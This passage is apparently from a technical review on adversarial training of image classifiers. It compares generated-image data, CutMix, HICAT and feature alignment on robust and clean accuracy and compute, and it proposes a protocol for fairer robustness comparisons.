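| Data-free distillation (DFARD) | ResNet-18 | About 10 million, all artificial | About 10 million | ? | About 14% of training time | 50,000, through the teacher | About 67% | 32.14% |

(The CutMix scores come from the AA+MT attacks and the others from AutoAttack. The WRN-94-16 row has "at least" because a second network, which may have had other training data, guided one of its generators.)

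At 5.7 units of classifier compute, a WRN-28-10 scores 57.50% with CutMix and 63.35% with a million EDM images. The generated images have a bigger lead at the larger budget, where the small network scores 67.31% with 20 million of them using 34 units, and the large network scores 60.07% with CutMix using 42 units.

Above 42 units, the table has no classifier trained only on the original images, so it doesn't show how much of the last ten points or so came from extra images and how much from extra compute. CutMix needed more than seven times the compute to gain 2.6 points, so compute alone is unlikely to close the gap, but none of these studies tested this.

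With the same pool and the same number of presentations, the ViT-B/2 slightly outperformed the WRN-70-16 and, by this estimate, used just over half the compute. Bartoldson and colleagues also matched the WRN-70-16's robustness with 20% less training compute by choosing a better combination of network and data. Any estimate of the data or compute needed for robustness therefore has to account for how well the method uses it.

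### How expensive could the generator be?

Even without knowing how much computation it took to train EDM, we can work out how much would change the comparison. Luo and colleagues measured 0.161 hours per epoch for TRADES with a WRN-28-10 on one RTX 4090 graphics card. At that speed, 400 epochs take 64 hours. The WRN-70-16 needs about 7.3 times as much computation, or about 470 hours if time grows in proportion.

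Assuming similar processors, the small network with a million EDM images takes 64 hours of training and 44 hours of sampling. Training the generator could take about 360 more hours before the total matched that of the large CutMix network. Even then, the small network would be 3.3 points more robust and take less compute to run.

Sampling takes a larger share of the total in some other runs. Generating 20 million EDM images takes about 180 GPU-hours, nearly half the 390 needed to train the WRN-28-10 on them. For the WRN-70-16 with 50 million images, sampling adds about a fifth to the training time. Reporting only the classifier's training time can therefore understate the total considerably, especially for small networks.

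### The same network with and without generated images

The most closely matched CIFAR-10 comparisons train models for 400 epochs with either CutMix or a million EDM-generated images. Robust accuracy is higher with the generated images, by 5.9 points for the WRN-28-10 and 5.5 points for the WRN-70-16 (65.54% against 60.07%). Within each pair, the models have the same architecture, see the same number of images during training, and use code derived from the same source. Slight differences in the attacks, weight averaging and label smoothing could account for a few tenths of a point.

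Huang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet leaves fewer questions open. They trained two networks for 100 epochs with and without 4 million generated images, then repeated this with their feature alignment, which pulls the classifier's features towards those of a diffusion model. All training used the ℓ∞ attack, not the ℓ2 attack. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Network | Added to adversarial training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack (4/255) | ℓ2 attack (2.0) |
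|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | Nothing | 71.91% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Alignment | 74.53% | 51.77% | 44.65% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Generated images | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ViT-B/16 | Nothing | 73.75% | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ViT-B/16 | Alignment | 76.23% | 52.95% | 55.41% |
| ViT-B/16 | Generated images | 74.67% | 54.88% | 50.75% |

Generated images helped more than alignment in both networks against the attack used in training. Alignment did better against the unfamiliar attack, where generated images made the transformer 2.5 points less robust than adding nothing. The size of this drop is uncertain because the result with generated images varied by about a point between runs. A benchmark that used only the training attack would not have shown the drop.

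Alignment lengthened training on ImageNet by about 13%. It also requires a trained diffusion model, but it doesn't require sampling any images. Both networks started from pretrained DINOv3 weights in every row, so the pretraining cannot explain the differences between rows. The gains might be different for networks trained from scratch.

The same study's CIFAR-10 results suggest something similar, but the networks compared are less well matched. With no generated images, an aligned WRN-34-10 scored 66.10% against an ℓ2 attack of 0.5, close to the 66.70% of a WRN-28-10 trained with a million EDM images. At the usual ℓ∞ limit, the WRN-28-10 was ahead by 5.6 points. It was also smaller and trained for twice as many epochs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generated images.

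Huang and colleagues also tried turning the generator into a classifier by attaching a classification layer to the EDM encoder and adversarially training the whole network on the original images. It reached 55.76%, half a point above their plain WRN-34-10, and each epoch took 1.35 times as long. The EDM model's weights were evidently much less useful as a starting point than its generated images were as training data.

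For CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists results for the IKL loss with and without generated images. A WRN-28-10 trained with 50 million generated images scores 39.18%, and a WRN-34-10 trained without them scores 31.91%. Network size cannot explain the difference, because the higher-scoring network is smaller. Training length might explain some of it, but the leaderboard does not list training lengths.

### Eight methods with the same small addition

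Most studies compare a new training method with older ones on the original images, or a new pool of added images with an older pool. Luo and colleagues gave eight methods the same added images, so we can see whether a better training method still helps when there are more images.

They trained a WRN-28-10 for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone, on CIFAR-10 plus 50,000 generated images, and on CIFAR-10 plus the 500,000 photographs that Carmon and colleagues selected. The table shows five of the methods. MART gives more weight to misclassified images, UIAT uses inverse adversarial examples as a reference, and DHAT, the predecessor of HICAT, always subtracts the background.

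| Method | Original images only | With 50,000 generated images | With 500,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 50.67% | 51.95% | 52.30% |
| AWP | 51.90% | 53.29% | 53.80% |
| UIAT | 52.17% | 54.59% | 55.20% |
| DHAT | 53.10% | 56.92% | 56.45% |
| HICAT | 54.56% | 58.11% | 57.55% |

Adding 50,000 generated images barely changed the ranking of the methods. The same images added 1.3 points to MART and 3.8 to DHAT, so the methods that were already better gained more. At this scale, choosing HICAT over MART helped as much as adding the images, and the two improvements did not cancel each other out.

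The results with photographs are harder to interpret. They are within a point of the results with generated images, even though there were ten times as many photographs. Carmon and colleagues reached 59.5% with the same photographs and architecture, using ordinary TRADES, which is two points above the best result here. The common schedule was therefore probably a poor one for so many photographs, and all the methods may have been undertrained on them. For this reason, the comparison doesn't establish that a generated image is as useful as ten photographs.

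Luo and colleagues then varied the number of generated images for HICAT:

| Generated images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 55.38% | 57.83% |
| 50,000 | 58.11% | 60.81% |
| 100,000 | 59.96% | 61.68% |
| 200,000 | 61.32% | 62.17% |

The HICAT paper reports that HICAT with 200,000 images nearly equals the result that Gowal and colleagues obtained with 100 million. It lists their scores as 61.38% and 62.20%, but the published AutoAttack scores for these networks are about 63.4% and 66.1%. HICAT is two points behind the published score with the smaller network and four behind with the larger, which would still be impressive with a five-hundredth of the images.

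The training lengths are also uncertain. Every run lasted 100 epochs, but Luo and colleagues do not say whether an epoch gets longer as generated images are added. If an epoch is always 50,000 image presentations, the classifier with 200,000 generated images had 5 million presentations, a quarter of the 20 million in a 400-epoch run. If an epoch is one pass through all 250,000 images, that classifier had 25 million presentations, and part of the improvement down the table comes from longer training.

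This affects how the result compares with EDM training. With 200,000 EDM images and 20 million presentations, the WRN-28-10 reached 59.91%, 1.4 points below HICAT. HICAT used either a quarter as much training as that EDM run or slightly more than it. On CIFAR-100, HICAT scored 36.20% with 50,000 generated images, while Wang and colleagues got 35.65% with a million EDM images. I would want to see someone else repeat the CIFAR-100 result before relying on it.

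HICAT takes 0.176 hours per epoch with the WRN-28-10, about 9% more than TRADES. The increase is this small partly because HICAT processes several versions of each image in parallel, so the time on one card may understate the extra computation. Preparing its background estimator takes another 0.041 hours. Neither figure includes the time to train the mask-generating network, which came pretrained from RobustBench.

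### What robustness costs in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, measures how much clean accuracy 186 robust models on RobustBench lose compared with ordinary ones. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 98 robust models average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12 points below the best ordinary model.

Much of that difference comes from comparing old networks with the best new one. The average drop is 7.6 points when the models are compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, and 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact architecture match.

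An ordinary WRN-28-10 gets 96.0% right, which gives a direct way to compare the training methods discussed here:

| Training of the WRN-28-10 | Clean accuracy | Points below an ordinary WRN-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| HICAT on the original images | 85.92% | 10.1 |
| 100 million DDPM images | 87.50% | 8.5 |
| 500,000 outside photographs | 89.7% | 6.3 |
| 1 million EDM images | 91.12% | 4.9 |
| 20 million EDM images | 92.44% | 3.6 |
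| 20 million EDM images and alignment | 93.17% | 2.8 |

Good generated images increase robustness and reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with it, though part of the improvement could come from differences in recipe and training length. Alignment without any generated images brought a WRN-34-10 to 89.18% clean accuracy, so adding images is not the only way to recover it.

*VanillaBench* has no exact match for the WRN-70-16 and substitutes a WRN-40-8, which scores 95.34%. The EDM-trained WRN-70-16 scores only 2.1 points lower, but the true drop is probably a bit larger, because the WRN-40-8 is a smaller network and scores lower than the WRN-28-10.

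The substitute reference for CIFAR-100 seems to be a mistake. *VanillaBench* puts the leading model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its reference. That implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the CIFAR-10 figure, although an ordinary WRN-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The leaderboard's average loss of 17.5 points is therefore too high. A safer figure is the average of 14.0 points for the ten models with exactly matched references. A WRN-28-10 trained with 50 million EDM images loses 8.2 points on CIFAR-100.

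Extra data also complicates comparisons with ordinary models. For ImageNet, the best ordinary model scores 91.0% both with and without the filter that is supposed to exclude models trained on extra data. That model is CoCa, whose training data included image-text data from outside ImageNet. An ordinary network with the same architecture and training data as the robust model is a better reference than the top model on a leaderboard.

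### A protocol for fair comparisons

Most of the uncertainty in these comparisons comes from a few missing numbers. A paper on robust training could supply them as follows:

1. **Count the images by source.** Give the number of original images, outside photographs and generated images in the pool. If a filter discarded some generated images, give the number sampled as well as the number kept.
2. **Count the presentations.** State how many times the network saw images from each source, the batch size and the number of updates. Define an epoch, or leave the word out.
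3. **List every model involved and its training data.** This includes the generator, the labeller, the filter, the mask maker, the teacher and any pretrained weights. A single column for extra data could then have three values: original images only, generated images from the original set, and outside images through any model.
4. **Report two compute totals.** One should cover only the classifier, for readers who can download the images. The other should include training the generator, sampling and filtering. Give FLOPs as well as hours on a named processor, because parallel processing can hide arithmetic and a faster card can hide almost anything.
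5. **Run two baselines.** The first should use the same network and the same number of presentations, with CutMix and weight averaging if the new method adds images. The second should have the same total compute and be free to spend it on a larger network.
6. **Test more than the training attack.** Report AutoAttack at the usual limit, an attack with a different distance measure, and clean accuracy beside that of an ordinary network with the same architecture. Choose the final version of the network on separate validation images. Results by class and on newly collected photographs would show whether an average hides weak classes or depends on the old test set.
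7. **Repeat at least one run.** Wang and colleagues could not afford to repeat every experiment, so they trained one small model five times and reported the spread. That is a reasonable compromise, and it is enough to show that a difference of 0.1 points means nothing.

CutMix, weight averaging, AWP and feature alignment all work on the original images, but nobody in these studies trained a WRN-70-16 on those 50,000 images with all four together. That would be the most useful missing baseline. Based on the timings above, one such run would take roughly 600 hours on a single RTX 4090. Huang and colleagues estimate that their whole study needed about 6,000 GPU-hours, mostly on faster cards.
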